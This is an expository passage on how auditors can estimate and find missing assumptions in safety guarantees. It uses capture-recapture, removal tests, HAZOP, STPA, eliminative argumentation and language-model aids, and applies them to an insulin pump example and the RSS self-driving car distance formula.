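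In a further experiment, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures from all causes to be less likely. If readers of a safety guarantee react the same way, leaving an assumption off the list will make the guarantee look stronger to them, when it should worry them more.

There is some dispute about why people react like this. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may fail to think of causes that the diagram does not show (availability). They may think of a missing cause but be unsure where it belongs, and count a bad ignition switch under "battery" (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important (credibility). If the explanation is ambiguity, the experiment exaggerates how much people overlooked. Students who trusted the diagram were being fairly sensible, since a competent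 engineer's diagram usually does show the main causes. But an auditor who does the same is no help, because an auditor's job is to check whether the engineer deserves that trust.

People who have done the searching may be better judges of what they missed. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) cites research in which software inspectors estimated what share of a document's defects they had found. The median error was zero, but that means only that about as many guesses were too high as too low, and an outsider can't check how an inspector arrived at a guess. The result is still a reason to ask auditors how many assumptions they think they missed.

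### Two teams and their overlap

Biologists usually can't count every animal in a forest, so they estimate the number by catching some, marking them and releasing them. Later they catch more and see how many carry marks. If most do, there are probably few animals that nobody has caught.

Capture-recapture estimation turns this reasoning into a number. Suppose the biologists mark $n_1$ animals on one day and catch $n_2$ on another, of which $m$ carry marks. If marked animals make up the same share of the later catch as of the whole population, $N$, then

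$$\frac{m}{n_2} = \frac{n_1}{N} \quad\text{so}\quad N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

The same formula can estimate how many assumptions a guarantee has, with two teams in place of the two days. Suppose Team A lists 14 assumptions, Team B lists 12, and 8 are on both lists. Team B found 8 of Team A's 14, or 57%. If it also found 57% of all the assumptions there are, then its 12 are 57% of the total, which must be

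$$\frac{14 \times 12}{8} = 21$$

Between them the teams have found 14 + 12 − 8 = 18 different assumptions, so about 3 are missing.

The contractors at Savannah River could have done this. But the later reviews built on the pre-mortems' list, so nobody knows how many of its 313 risks the reviewers would have found unaided. If they had worked separately and found, say, 200 of those risks as well as their own 112, the formula would have given a total of about 488. The pre-mortems and later reviews together would have missed about 63.

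Now suppose the guarantee has 9 more assumptions that neither team could have found, because everyone on both teams takes them for granted. One might be that the patient wears only one insulin pump. These 9 appear on neither list, so the overlap is still 8 and the estimate is still 21, although the true total is 30. The teams believe they have found 86% of the assumptions and are missing 3, when they have found 60% and are missing 12. The estimate would still be 21 if there were 90 such assumptions.

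### When the formula goes wrong

The formula is reliable only if the teams search independently and every assumption is equally easy to find. Both teams must also examine the same version of the guarantee, which is easy to arrange.

Teams that confer, or that trained in the same place, tend to find the same assumptions, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Teams that specialise can make it too high. If mathematicians search the proof while nurses search the pump's manual, they may find many assumptions but share almost none, and the formula will then give a huge total. If they share none, it gives no total, because it would mean dividing by zero. Anyone planning an audit therefore has to choose between teams with different backgrounds, which will probably find more of the missing assumptions, and teams that search the same material, which give a more meaningful estimate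 of how many are left.

If some assumptions are much harder to find than others, the formula can badly underestimate the total, even when teams have some chance of finding every assumption. Suppose a guarantee has 30 assumptions, 15 obvious and 15 obscure, and each team has an 80% chance of finding each obvious one and a 10% chance of finding each obscure one. On average, a team will find 13.5 assumptions, and two independent teams will share 9.75. The formula then gives a total of about 19. Together the teams will have found about 17, so they will conclude that they are missing one or two when they are missing about 13, nearly all of them obscure.

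Someone also has to decide when two differently worded assumptions are the same. In the example with 14 and 12 assumptions, a strict judge might accept only 6 matches, which gives an estimated total of 28, with 8 missing from both lists. A lenient judge who accepts 10 matches would get a total of about 17, with less than one missing. Assumptions can be worded broadly or narrowly, so two reasonable judges could easily differ by that much.

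### How well does it count software defects?

Software inspectors read a document to find its defects before anyone builds on it, and their managers would like to know when to stop. According to Briand and colleagues, Eick and colleagues were the first to apply capture-recapture to such inspections, in the early 1990s. Their 1992 paper covers 13 inspection meetings, most of which dealt with 20 to 50 discovered defects. Nobody knew how many defects the documents contained, so Eick's team checked the estimates by asking the inspectors whether they seemed plausible, and the inspectors said they did. This is weak support, because if the inspectors had all missed the same defects, an estimate that left those out would still have seemed plausible to them.

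Briand and his colleagues ran a harder test, using documents with known defects. In two earlier experiments, software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had each inspected requirements documents, which describe what a program must do. The eight documents each had between 15 and 29 defects, some of which were omissions. Briand's team estimated the total number of defects from what every possible group of two to six inspectors had found, and compared each estimate with the true number. They tried six estimators, including some that allow for some defects being harder to find than others.

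The estimates were generally too low, especially for small groups:

| Estimator | Median error, two inspectors | Median error, three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Treats all inspectors and all defects alike | −36% | −28% |
| Allows for better and worse inspectors | −45% | −34% |
| Allows for easier and harder defects (the "jackknife") | −52% | −28% |

The researchers considered an error of more than 20% too large to be practical, and concluded that no estimator was good enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more experienced inspectors, they recommended the jackknife. Some other estimators came closer on average but were occasionally far too high, including one estimate, with three inspectors, that was 15 times the true number.

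The two-team formula is one of the estimators that allow for differences in skill between searchers but treat every item as equally hard to find. If the estimate of 21 assumptions were 45% too low, the true total would be about 38, and the teams would have missed 20 instead of 3. This is only an illustration, because teams looking for assumptions may do better or worse than single inspectors looking for defects.

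Briand's team corrected the estimate for each document using the error on the other documents. This reduced the typical error to almost nothing overall, but it made the estimates more scattered. Estimates that had been very low were still too low, so the correction failed for the small groups that needed it most, and estimates that had been roughly accurate became too high.

The estimates can be too high as well as too low. Briand and colleagues describe experiments on program code in which Runeson and Wohlin found that one common estimator was consistently too high, apparently because the inspectors had already found nearly every defect.

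These results are also hard to use as evidence about invisible assumptions, because Briand's team could compare an estimate with the truth only when somebody had already found the defects. In the NASA documents, these defects had come to light later in development. A defect that nobody noticed would not have counted towards the true number. So the experiment shows how well the estimators count defects that people can find, and even for those the estimates were usually too low.

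### Deleting assumptions on purpose

Another way to measure recall is to delete some known assumptions from a list and count how many an audit restores. In 1972 Mills proposed a similar method for software, which was to plant artificial defects before testing. If the testers find 7 of 10 planted defects and 14 real ones, and real defects are as easy to find as planted ones, there are about $14 / 0.7 = 20$ real defects in total.

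In a removal test of a safety guarantee, someone outside the audit would delete several load-bearing assumptions and every passage that mentions them. The audit team would search the remaining material for the missing assumptions without knowing how many there were. A judge who did not know which technique the team had used would then decide which of them the team had recovered.

The choice of deletions affects what the test measures. If the organiser deletes the premise that the patient starts with no active insulin, the team could get credit for finding an assumption that a verifier can also find. Deleting "the patient wears only one pump" tests whether people can find an assumption that the verifier can't.

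The judge should also record how many assumptions the team listed in total, because a team that listed 2,000 might well recover every deleted assumption but produce a list that nobody could use.

Suppose an audit restores 7 of 10 deleted assumptions. Its measured recall is 70%, but with only ten deletions, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%. A team with a true recall of 35% would restore 7 or more about one time in forty, and a team with a true recall of 93% would restore 7 or fewer about as often. The technique could therefore be missing almost two-thirds of assumptions, or only one in fourteen.

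Showing that recall is very high takes many more deletions. An audit whose true recall is 95% will restore all of $n$ deletions with probability $0.95^n$, if each is a separate trial. This first falls below 5% at $n = 59$:

$$0.95^{58} \approx 0.051 \qquad 0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$$

To show with 95% confidence that recall is above 95%, an audit would have to restore 59 deleted assumptions without missing any. If it missed one, it would need 93 deletions. RAND's longer Army list had only 72 assumptions before the planning units added theirs, so the organisers would probably have to combine deletions from several guarantees. They would then be measuring average recall, which might hide poor recall on one guarantee. Deletions from the same guarantee are also not fully independent trials. A team may restore or miss three related assumptions together, depending on whether it thinks about how patients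 behave, so the true uncertainty is larger than these figures suggest.

Even an audit with 95% recall would have about a one-in-three chance of missing at least one of eight load-bearing assumptions.

### Known assumptions may be easier to find

The removal test has a bias that a larger sample can't fix. Mills's method requires planted defects to be as hard to find as real ones, and Musa and colleagues argued in the 1980s that planted ones are much easier to find. A deleted assumption is not artificial in the same way, but it has a similar weakness because somebody has already noticed it and put it into words, unlike the assumptions that nobody has noticed. Auditors may also have seen it on the lists of similar systems. Even after careful editing, the documents may contain traces of it, such as a warning in the manual that makes no sense without it.

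A team could therefore restore all 59 deleted assumptions and still miss the second pump, if the person who wrote the original list had never thought of it.

A better test would use assumptions that the original authors missed and that were discovered only later, perhaps because something went wrong. The torpedo experiment did much the same with risks. The organisers would have to choose auditors who had not heard about the failure, and would need enough cases to get a narrower interval than one like 35% to 93%. As in that experiment, the test can't include assumptions that have not yet failed.

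### Rejecting a list and accepting one

The bias matters less for comparing techniques. If half the teams use a pre-mortem, half use a key assumptions check, and all work from the same shortened list, easy deletions will raise both scores. The comparison could still mislead if one technique is better at finding obvious assumptions and the other at finding obscure ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 80% recall, researchers would need about 82 attempted restorations per technique, again treating each as a separate trial. They could get these from eight or nine teams per technique with ten deletions each.

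A removal test can also reveal a bad audit, because an audit that finds only a few of the deleted assumptions is unlikely to do better with assumptions nobody has noticed.

Capture-recapture is more useful for showing that a particular list is incomplete. Team B found 4 assumptions that Team A missed, so if all 4 are real, Team A's list lacks at least 4, regardless of the formula. The formula's estimate that the combined list lacks 3 more is less certain, but if the teams looked in the same places, it is more likely to be too low than too high. An auditor could treat it as a rough lower bound.

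According to Slovic and colleagues, reviewers of the US government's 1975 study of nuclear reactor accidents were certain that it had understated its margins of error, but added, "We cannot say by how much."

A reader's impression that a list looks complete can't establish a minimum number of missing assumptions or show whether one list is more complete than another. None of these measures gives a maximum, which is what a patient or a regulator most needs. If two independent teams produce lists with little in common, a regulator has good grounds for sending the guarantee back for more work. If their lists are almost identical, the teams may have found everything or missed the same assumptions, and the regulator can't tell which from the lists.

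## How do safety engineers already search for missing assumptions?

Safety engineers search for missing assumptions indirectly, by looking for hazards, the conditions that can lead to an accident. Anyone who relies on a safety analysis is assuming that any hazard missing from it won't arise. Engineers have searched for hazards systematically for more than sixty years, and their procedures rely less on imagination than the planners' do. Someone running a pre-mortem asks one broad question, why the plan failed, while engineers work through a long list of narrower questions, one part of the system at a time.

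### Guide words for every flow

The chemical company ICI laid the basis for the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in 1963, according to Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment*. Feltoe's *HAZOP failure* (2013) calls it probably the most widely used way of identifying hazards in the process industry. A team goes through a drawing of the plant line by line and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to what should happen there. The team uses each word to think of a deviation, such as "reverse flow", then looks for its causes, its consequences and ways to prevent it.

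Suppose a team does this for the tube that carries insulin from a pump to a patient. "No flow" suggests a blocked tube, which might later clear and release the insulin built up behind it. "Reverse flow" would leave less insulin in the body than the pump's record shows, so it could not cause an overdose by itself. "More flow" could lead the team to think of the air bubbles that form when an aircraft climbs. Another standard guide word, "other than", suggests that the cartridge contains the wrong insulin. Some insulin is twice as concentrated as the usual kind, and a pump that measures volume would deliver two units of it for each one it recorded. The engineer's proof assumes that this never happens, which is another assumption the engineer did not write down.

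The guide word "as well as" should reveal the second pump, but that depends on where the team applies it. It suggests air as well as insulin when applied to the tube, and insulin from another source as well as this pump when applied to everything entering the body. So the drawing limits the search, much as the engineer's choice of variables limited the verifier, although people can at least think beyond the drawing.

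### Accidents in which nothing breaks

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a newer method. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) quotes the STPA handbook's explanation that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components, "none of which may have failed". For example, two insulin pumps could both work perfectly but interact unsafely.

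Analysts begin by deciding which losses and hazards matter. They then draw a control structure, which is a diagram showing who or what gives commands to each part of the system and what feedback they receive. For every command, which STPA calls a control action, they ask whether it could lead to a hazard in four situations:

- nobody gives the command
- somebody gives it, but it is the wrong command in the circumstances
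- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it stops too soon or goes on too long.

Finally they work out how each unsafe control action could come about.

A patient has to give an old insulin pump the command to shut down before starting a new one. If the patient doesn't give the command, gives it an hour late, or gives up halfway through the procedure, both pumps deliver insulin. The four questions lead analysts to the second pump almost immediately, as long as the diagram shows the patient as somebody who gives commands. An engineer who started from the proof might draw only the software and the pump. The analysts would then have to notice for themselves that an ordinary dose is unsafe when insulin is also coming from elsewhere.

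### A doubt about every step

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has some property such as safety. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013), in *Eliminative Induction*, proposed building confidence in an assurance case by looking for reasons to doubt it and eliminating them one at a time. (This is Ari Klein, not the Gary Klein who invented the pre-mortem.) Engineers now call the method eliminative argumentation and each reason for doubt a defeater.

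There are three kinds of defeater. Suppose somebody argues that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A rebutting defeater is a counterexample to the claim, such as that Tweety is a penguin. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, such as that Tweety may really be a bat. An undercutting defeater is a reason the conclusion might not follow even if the evidence is true, such as that Tweety may be too young to fly yet.

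The reviewer looks for counterexamples to every claim, reasons each piece of evidence might be invalid, and conditions under which each inference would fail. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes this as asking engineers to argue that their own system is unsafe, so that confirmation bias helps them find faults. A pre-mortem similarly asks planners to assume their plan has failed and explain why.

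Goodenough and Weinstock (2015), in *Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World*, apply the method to proofs. In their small example, a proof shows that a right-angled triangle with sides of 3 and 4 has a third side of 5. The claim is about a physical triangle, whose third side should be within 0.02 of 5 with 99% confidence. But the measurements are uncertain by 0.02 for each side and one degree for the angle, also with 99% confidence. Putting these into

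$$C = \sqrt{A^2 + B^2 - 2AB\cos\theta}$$

they find only 66% confidence that the third side is within 0.02 of 5. The proof is correct, and the claim about the real triangle still lacks enough support. Most of the uncertainty comes from the angle, so measuring that more accurately would help most.

Their general scheme treats the step from "this holds in the model" to "this holds in the real system" as an inference with its own defeaters. One defeater is that the model's structure or assumed environment doesn't match the system. For the insulin pump, this defeater directs the reviewer to the step the verifier took for granted. It gives little help with what to look for there, but HAZOP's guide words or STPA's four questions could help with that.

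Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein also have a defeater for incompleteness. Their main example is a medical device whose keypad might lead users to enter the wrong numbers. The designers have dealt with three problems: pressing two keys at once, ambiguous markings, and a single press that registers twice. They infer that the keypad won't cause entry errors, unless it has design flaws nobody has identified. Writing down this doubt prevents people from forgetting it, but evidence about the three known problems can't eliminate it. The same doubt applies to any list of assumptions.

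They express confidence as the number of doubts eliminated out of the number identified, so a claim with four of six doubts eliminated scores "4 out of 6". They stress that this score is not a probability, and that the two remaining doubts matter more than the score. The warning is sensible because a reviewer who had thought of only the four easy doubts would have reported "4 out of 4" for the same claim.

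### When is the search finished?

| Method | What people search | What prompts them | Who takes part | When they stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption-based planning | A finished plan | What must be true for this action to be right? | Outside auditors and the planners | They agree on a list |
| Key assumptions check | A judgment | What must be true for this to be valid? | The analysts, ideally with outsiders | They have cut the list to what the judgment needs |
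| Pre-mortem | An imagined failure | Why did it happen? | The project team, perhaps with a "wild card" | They run out of reasons or time |
| HAZOP | A drawing of the system | Guide words for every element | Specialists in design, operation and maintenance | They have applied every word to every element |
| STPA | A control diagram | Four questions about every command | Analysts who know the system or can ask people who do | They have covered every command and its scenarios |
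| Eliminative argumentation | An argument | What could defeat this claim, inference or evidence? | The argument's writers and reviewers | They find no further doubt credible |

HAZOP and STPA appeal to auditors because somebody can check whether the team finished. Ten flows and seven guide words, for example, make 70 questions, and a regulator can see whether the team answered them all. But the team may still have missed some of the answers or left a flow off the drawing.

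Goodenough and colleagues admit that someone using eliminative argumentation can always raise another doubt, and in practice they stop when a claim seems too obvious to question. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends continuing until reviewers have either refuted each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt, but they can do this only for defeaters they have thought of. An unrecognised assumption is often one that seemed too obvious to mention, so reviewers could easily stop before they reach it.

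The engineers' methods also make it easier to involve people with different knowledge, because everyone works on the same question at once. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) notes that HAZOP workshops usually involve many partners to make the analysis more likely to be complete. In the version it describes, one analyst works from detailed diagrams that engineers or medical staff helped to draw, and lists the assumptions the analyst had to make so that the experts can check them. An auditor of a guarantee could ask for the same kind of list.

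### How many known hazards do the methods find?

*On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (1985), by Jouko Suokas of the Finnish research centre VTT, tested HAZOP and a method for analysing hazards at work. Suokas had separate teams analyse the same system, compared their findings with those of other methods, and checked them against real accidents. The analyses produced a lot of information useful for preventing accidents, but had obvious gaps. He attributed many of the omissions to people searching by rules of thumb, even when they had a set procedure, rather than by an algorithm that would cover every possibility.

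In *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) measured how much the methods miss. They collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a data bank, then judged which contributing factors the four methods would have identified. The methods were HAZOP, failure mode and effects analysis (which goes through the ways each component could fail), action error analysis and a tree-structured management checklist.

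| Where the contributing factor lay | Share the methods would have identified |
|---|---|
| Physical equipment | 66% |
| People's actions | 49% |
| Management and information | 33% |
| All factors | 55% |

Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' mistakes about the state of the process were the hardest to identify. This is worrying for a guarantee whose missing assumptions are about how people use a system. If an audit had an independent 55% chance of finding each of eight missing assumptions, it would find all eight less than 1% of the time.

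However, Suokas and Pyy judged what the four methods would have found only after the accidents had happened, so hindsight may have made their figures too high. The figures could also be too low for hazards in general, since accidents presumably come disproportionately from hazards that a plant's engineers had overlooked. The result is also almost forty years old. But unlike most of the evidence on the planners' methods, it comes from a comparison with problems that really occurred.

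There is a good argument that STPA should find hazards that failure mode analysis misses. An analyst who asks how each of a pump's components could fail has no reason to consider how two working pumps could create a hazard together. Teikari (2014) used case examples to compare STPA with failure mode analysis, HAZOP and fault trees for the control systems of nuclear plants. Such examples can show what kind of hazard each method draws attention to, but not what share of the hazards it finds.

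A method that produces a longer list need not cover more hazards, because some of the items may have the same cause. Comparing methods by the number of items they produce would favour STPA. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports several unsafe control actions for each command and calls this typical.

### Asking a language model to find the gaps

Researchers have tried using language models for this work because the models can answer hundreds of narrow questions in minutes. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to run STPA on an emergency braking system and a system for managing electricity demand. They concluded that ChatGPT might not be reliable enough without human intervention. Models have improved a lot since then, but *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*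 (2026) still calls for better prompts, specialised training and improved reasoning to make the results more reliable.

*CoDefeater* (2024) comes closest to measuring recall. Gohar and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to find defeaters in two assurance cases, then compared its answers with lists of 103 and 20 defeaters that people had already identified. The model fully matched more than half, missed fewer than 15%, and partially matched the rest. It was weaker on implicit assumptions, which an audit most needs to find. The researchers mention that some suggestions were far-fetched but don't count them, so we can't tell how many useless suggestions a reviewer would have to read for each good one.

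In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), the NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman reviewed 14 works on language models and assurance cases and concluded that none had shown the models to be effective. The reference examples used to test the models came from papers published before the models' training ended, so a model may have been reproducing what it had read. They were also small academic examples. *SAFARI* (2026) addresses the problem of size by testing models on real hazard analyses from the car industry, but even a perfect match with the engineers' work would not show that a model could find what the engineers had missed.

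In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger (2025) had eight practitioners use a model while developing assurance cases. They added about 32% of the defeaters it suggested to their cases. Of all the defeaters in the study, about 30% came only from the model and about 23% only from people. If both found the other 47%, people found 70% of the combined list and the model found 77%. Nobody knew how many defeaters there were to find, so these figures don't measure recall.

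In a separate assessment of 171 generated defeaters, reviewers judged about 5% irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair, and about 52% gave specific information about what was wrong, where and why. But reviewers may disagree about what counts as useful. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, compared two experts' ratings of these defeaters. For 75 defeaters about a car's cruise control, the experts gave the same score to the explanation of why the defeater mattered in 42 cases (56%), while chance would have produced 57%, given how often each expert used each score. On the other components, they agreed only slightly more often than chance. The share of a model's suggestions judged useless therefore depends heavily on who judges them.

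Tests of the planners' own techniques are even less direct. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt that combines a pre-mortem with alternative scenarios, but it measures forecast quality, not how many assumptions a model finds. Reber and colleagues used a pre-mortem as one of the prompts asking models for their cruxes in advance, but they pooled the answers, so the pre-mortem has no score of its own. When they extracted cruxes from one finished basketball forecast, they recovered 28.6% of the cruxes found by comparing all nine forecasts, less than the 37.8% expected from a random shuffle.

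*HiddenLens* (2026) targets unstated assumptions more directly, describing a sequence of language-model steps to detect, classify and resolve them in software requirements. Earlier tools might flag a vague word without identifying what the writer was assuming. The paper also cites industry reports that developers don't consistently document their assumptions, although the safety standard IEC 61508 requires them to.

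Language models also leave assumptions out of their own work. *How Far Are We?* (2026) studies the assumptions language models make when they build mathematical models for contest problems. It reports missing conditions at a rate of about 35–42%, hidden idealised assumptions at about 11–17%, and openly unrealistic assumptions at below 6%. If a language model helps to write a guarantee's world model, an auditor should probably worry more about reasonable-looking assumptions with unstated conditions than about absurd ones.

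Viger argues that using a model to suggest defeaters is fairly safe, since a false suggestion creates unnecessary doubt rather than false confidence. That is true of each suggestion, but Graydon and Lehman point out that supervising a model is a different task from thinking through the argument oneself, and nobody knows how well people supervise models. A team that has reviewed fifty suggestions may feel that it has searched thoroughly and stop looking. Graydon and Lehman suggest comparing the models with a cheaper alternative, a checklist of common defeaters for engineers to use.

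## What do the three techniques find in a real safety guarantee?

The insulin pump example is invented, which makes it easy to choose what its proof leaves out. We can also try the techniques on a published proof about self-driving cars. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. RSS includes a proof that a car will not hit the car ahead if it keeps a computed distance and brakes when the model requires it.

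They wanted a proof because road testing would take too long. By their figures, human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours, and the public would probably expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Confirming that on the road would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again whenever they changed the planning software.

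*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) reports that Intel and Mobileye had RSS running in a test fleet by 2019, and also examines the model for gaps. Researchers still build on RSS. For example, *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts it to cars that leave some of the driving to outside computers.

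### The distance formula

Two cars drive the same way along a single lane. The front car may brake hard at any moment, and the rear car needs a little time to react. The rear car must stay at least this far behind:

$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's reaction time. When the front car brakes, the rear car might be speeding up, at a rate of at most $a$, until it reacts. It then brakes at a rate of at least $b_r$, its assured braking, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most $b_f$. If the formula gives a negative number, the safe distance is zero.

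The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is the distance it covers while braking. The last is the distance the front car covers while braking, which the formula subtracts because the rear car can use that stretch of road too.

If the gap falls below $d$, the rear car must brake at $b_r$ or more once its reaction time is over, and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof shows that the cars cannot collide during this response. They can't collide while the gap is safe either, so the argument covers the whole journey.

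Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the rear car's reaction time is 1 second, and it may accelerate at 3 m/s² during that second. Its assured braking is 4 m/s², and the front car's hardest braking is 8 m/s². The safe distance is

$$30 + 1.5 + 136.125 - 56.25 \approx 111.4 \text{ metres}$$

If a wet road cuts the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², the third term grows to 181.5 m and the safe distance to 156.8 m. If the road is dry but the front car hits an obstacle and stops instantly, the last term disappears and the safe distance is 167.6 m.

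A car that had left a gap of only 111.4 m could hit the front car at 16.5 m/s (59 km/h) on the wet road, and at 21.2 m/s (76 km/h) if the front car stopped dead. It could still avoid a crash, because 4 m/s² is only the minimum braking rate. Braking at 6.8 m/s² would stop it just in time behind the obstacle, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that it will brake that hard.

### What the paper says it assumes

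For the single-lane case, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state these assumptions:

- The front car never brakes harder than $b_f$.
- No car drives backwards.
- The rear car reacts within $\rho$, and keeps to its limits on acceleration and braking.
- Cars do not move sideways.
- The car's hardware and software work without errors.

The formula also assumes that the distance and both speeds are correct, and the paper deals with sensing errors separately. Another assumption, that the rear car's assured braking is weaker than the front car's hardest braking, appears only in the proof.

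The paper states the limits of its braking assumptions. It says that if the front car brakes harder than $b_f$, "the inductive proof breaks and there might be an accident", and that the rear car cannot determine how good the front car's brakes are. It also says that the braking limits could differ on wet roads, ice and snow. So an auditor who pointed out that roads get wet would not have found an unstated assumption, though the car still has to determine that the road is wet.

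Later parts of the paper add rules for lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and hidden objects. They also change the guarantee. The full model guarantees only that the car will never cause an accident, not that it will never have one, because somebody can always drive into it.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the values, since these determine what one driver may assume about another. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, published an industry standard for such assumptions, IEEE 2846-2022, in April 2022, and it remains active (IEEE, 2022). It lists the minimum reasonable assumptions and foreseeable scenarios that developers must consider when they build a safety model for automated driving. An amendment, 2846a, covers more scenarios and road users. In May 2026, IEEE was selling the amendment as an approved draft and planned to publish the formal version that summer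 (IEEE, 2026).

The standard leaves out errors in perception and prediction, and the IEEE working group behind it says it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. Its assumptions are about how other road users behave, so a developer could consider every assumption and still not think of a load falling from a lorry.

### Assumption-based planning: why subtract the last term?

Assumption-based planning starts from a real choice, and the clearest one in this formula is the decision to include the last term. The designers could have required the rear car to treat the front car as stationary, but they rejected this because it "does not allow a normal flow of traffic". If every car is 5 m long and drives at 30 m/s, a lane carries about 930 cars an hour at the formula's spacing of 111.4 m, but only about 630 at the 167.6 m needed if the front car is treated as stationary.

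So the formula counts the 56.25 m that the front car needs to stop as road available to the rear car. This is right only if the front car travels that far without hitting anything. In principle, the designers' limit on braking rules out such a collision, but someone who reads "brakes no harder than 8 m/s²" will probably think about the brakes, not about the front car hitting a boulder.

The rear car also needs those 56 metres of road to stay clear after the front car has driven over them. The method uncovers this assumption, which has no variable in the model. If the vehicle in front is a lorry and part of its load falls off and stays where it lands, the rear car needs 167.6 m to stop behind it. A sliding load is less of a problem because, if it slows at 5 m/s², it slides 90 m, which is further than the lorry would travel under hard braking.

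The fallen load and the front car that stops dead require the same distance, so an engineer who sets $b_f$ to infinity because some cars have very good brakes also protects the car from a load that nobody has thought of. But this setting reduces the lane's capacity by a third, and nobody would accept that loss without knowing what it was for. No such setting exists for the second insulin pump.

Another choice is to use one value of $b_r$ for the whole stop in the third term. This is right only if the tyres' grip stays the same throughout, so a patch of ice halfway would make it wrong.

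The next step is to identify signposts and hedges. A temperature near freezing is a good signpost for ice, and Koopman and colleagues suggest that a car could slow down before driving onto a bridge in such weather. A load gives little warning before it falls unless it is visibly loose, so the sensible hedge is to stay further behind open lorries. A car can do this only if its software distinguishes open lorries from other vehicles, which the formula doesn't do.

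### Key assumptions check: does each premise always hold?

The judgment to check is "A car that stays 111.4 m behind will not hit the car ahead." Because this judgment comes from a formula, a group that challenges its premises can also calculate how much each failure matters:

| Premise | A way for it to fail | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| The rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or more | A wet road cuts this to 3 m/s² | 156.8 m |
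| The front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less | It brakes at 9.8 m/s² | 121.7 m |
| The front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less | It stops dead against an obstacle | 167.6 m |
| The rear car reacts within 1 second | It takes 1.5 seconds | 140.9 m |
| The rear car knows both speeds | The front car is doing 28 m/s, not 30 | 118.6 m |
| The road is level | A 5% downhill slope takes 0.49 m/s² from both cars' braking | 126.7 m |

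The group can conclude that an obstacle matters far more than a small error in speed. The limit of 8 m/s² also looks vulnerable. According to Koopman and colleagues, most vehicles are not built to brake harder than about 9.8 m/s², but that is above 8, and an owner can fit better brakes or tyres.

Only the last premise in the table is missing from the paper's list. The paper states the others, and the check adds ways they could fail. That is still useful to an operator, who needs to know that "brakes at 4 m/s² or more" means checking the tyres and the weather.

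Challenging the premises separately can mislead. On a wet road with an obstacle ahead, the rear car needs 213 m, more than either problem requires alone. But if rain weakens both cars' brakes by a quarter, the rear car needs only 138 m, because the front car also takes longer to stop. The worst case is when the front car has grip and the rear car doesn't. Koopman and colleagues describe a front car that brakes hard on a cleared track through snow while the car behind, slightly off the track, has its tyres on ice.

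The check ends by cutting the list, and "no car drives backwards" looks like an easy cut for two cars doing 108 km/h. Koopman and colleagues have a case for keeping it. A car slides down one side of an icy valley and partway up the other. The car behind left a large gap, but it slides to the bottom as well, and the front car then slides back down into it. (The full model has a separate formula for cars moving towards each other, but it relies on both cars being able to brake.)

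### Pre-mortem: how did the car crash?

The leader of a pre-mortem has to decide what to announce. "Our car obeyed the rule and hit the car ahead" invites engineers to look for the reason among the formula's own quantities. "Our car obeyed the rule, and its passenger is in hospital" allows for more kinds of crash. The team might write down that:

- a load fell from the lorry in front
- a car from the next lane cut in 40 m ahead
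- the car ahead swerved at the last moment around a stationary car
- a lorry behind could not stop and pushed our car forward
- our car measured the distance to the back of a lorry, but pipes stuck out two metres behind it.

A car that hits a fallen load has not hit the car ahead, so the single-lane guarantee technically still holds. The gap is in the specification as well as the list of assumptions. A team that starts by imagining an injured passenger can find this gap without noticing that the failure is outside the specification.

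The push from behind and the overhanging pipes are different because both violate assumptions the guarantee already relies on. A car that a lorry is pushing does not slow at 4 m/s², and the formula measures the gap to the rearmost point of the vehicle ahead. But someone reading the written premises would be unlikely to think of either case.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss the swerve themselves. They let a car assume that the vehicle ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it, because normal motorway driving would otherwise be impossible. Even a car that can brake at 10 m/s² needs 45 m to stop from 30 m/s, and drivers often leave much less. The researchers call the assumption reasonable but admit that it may not hold.

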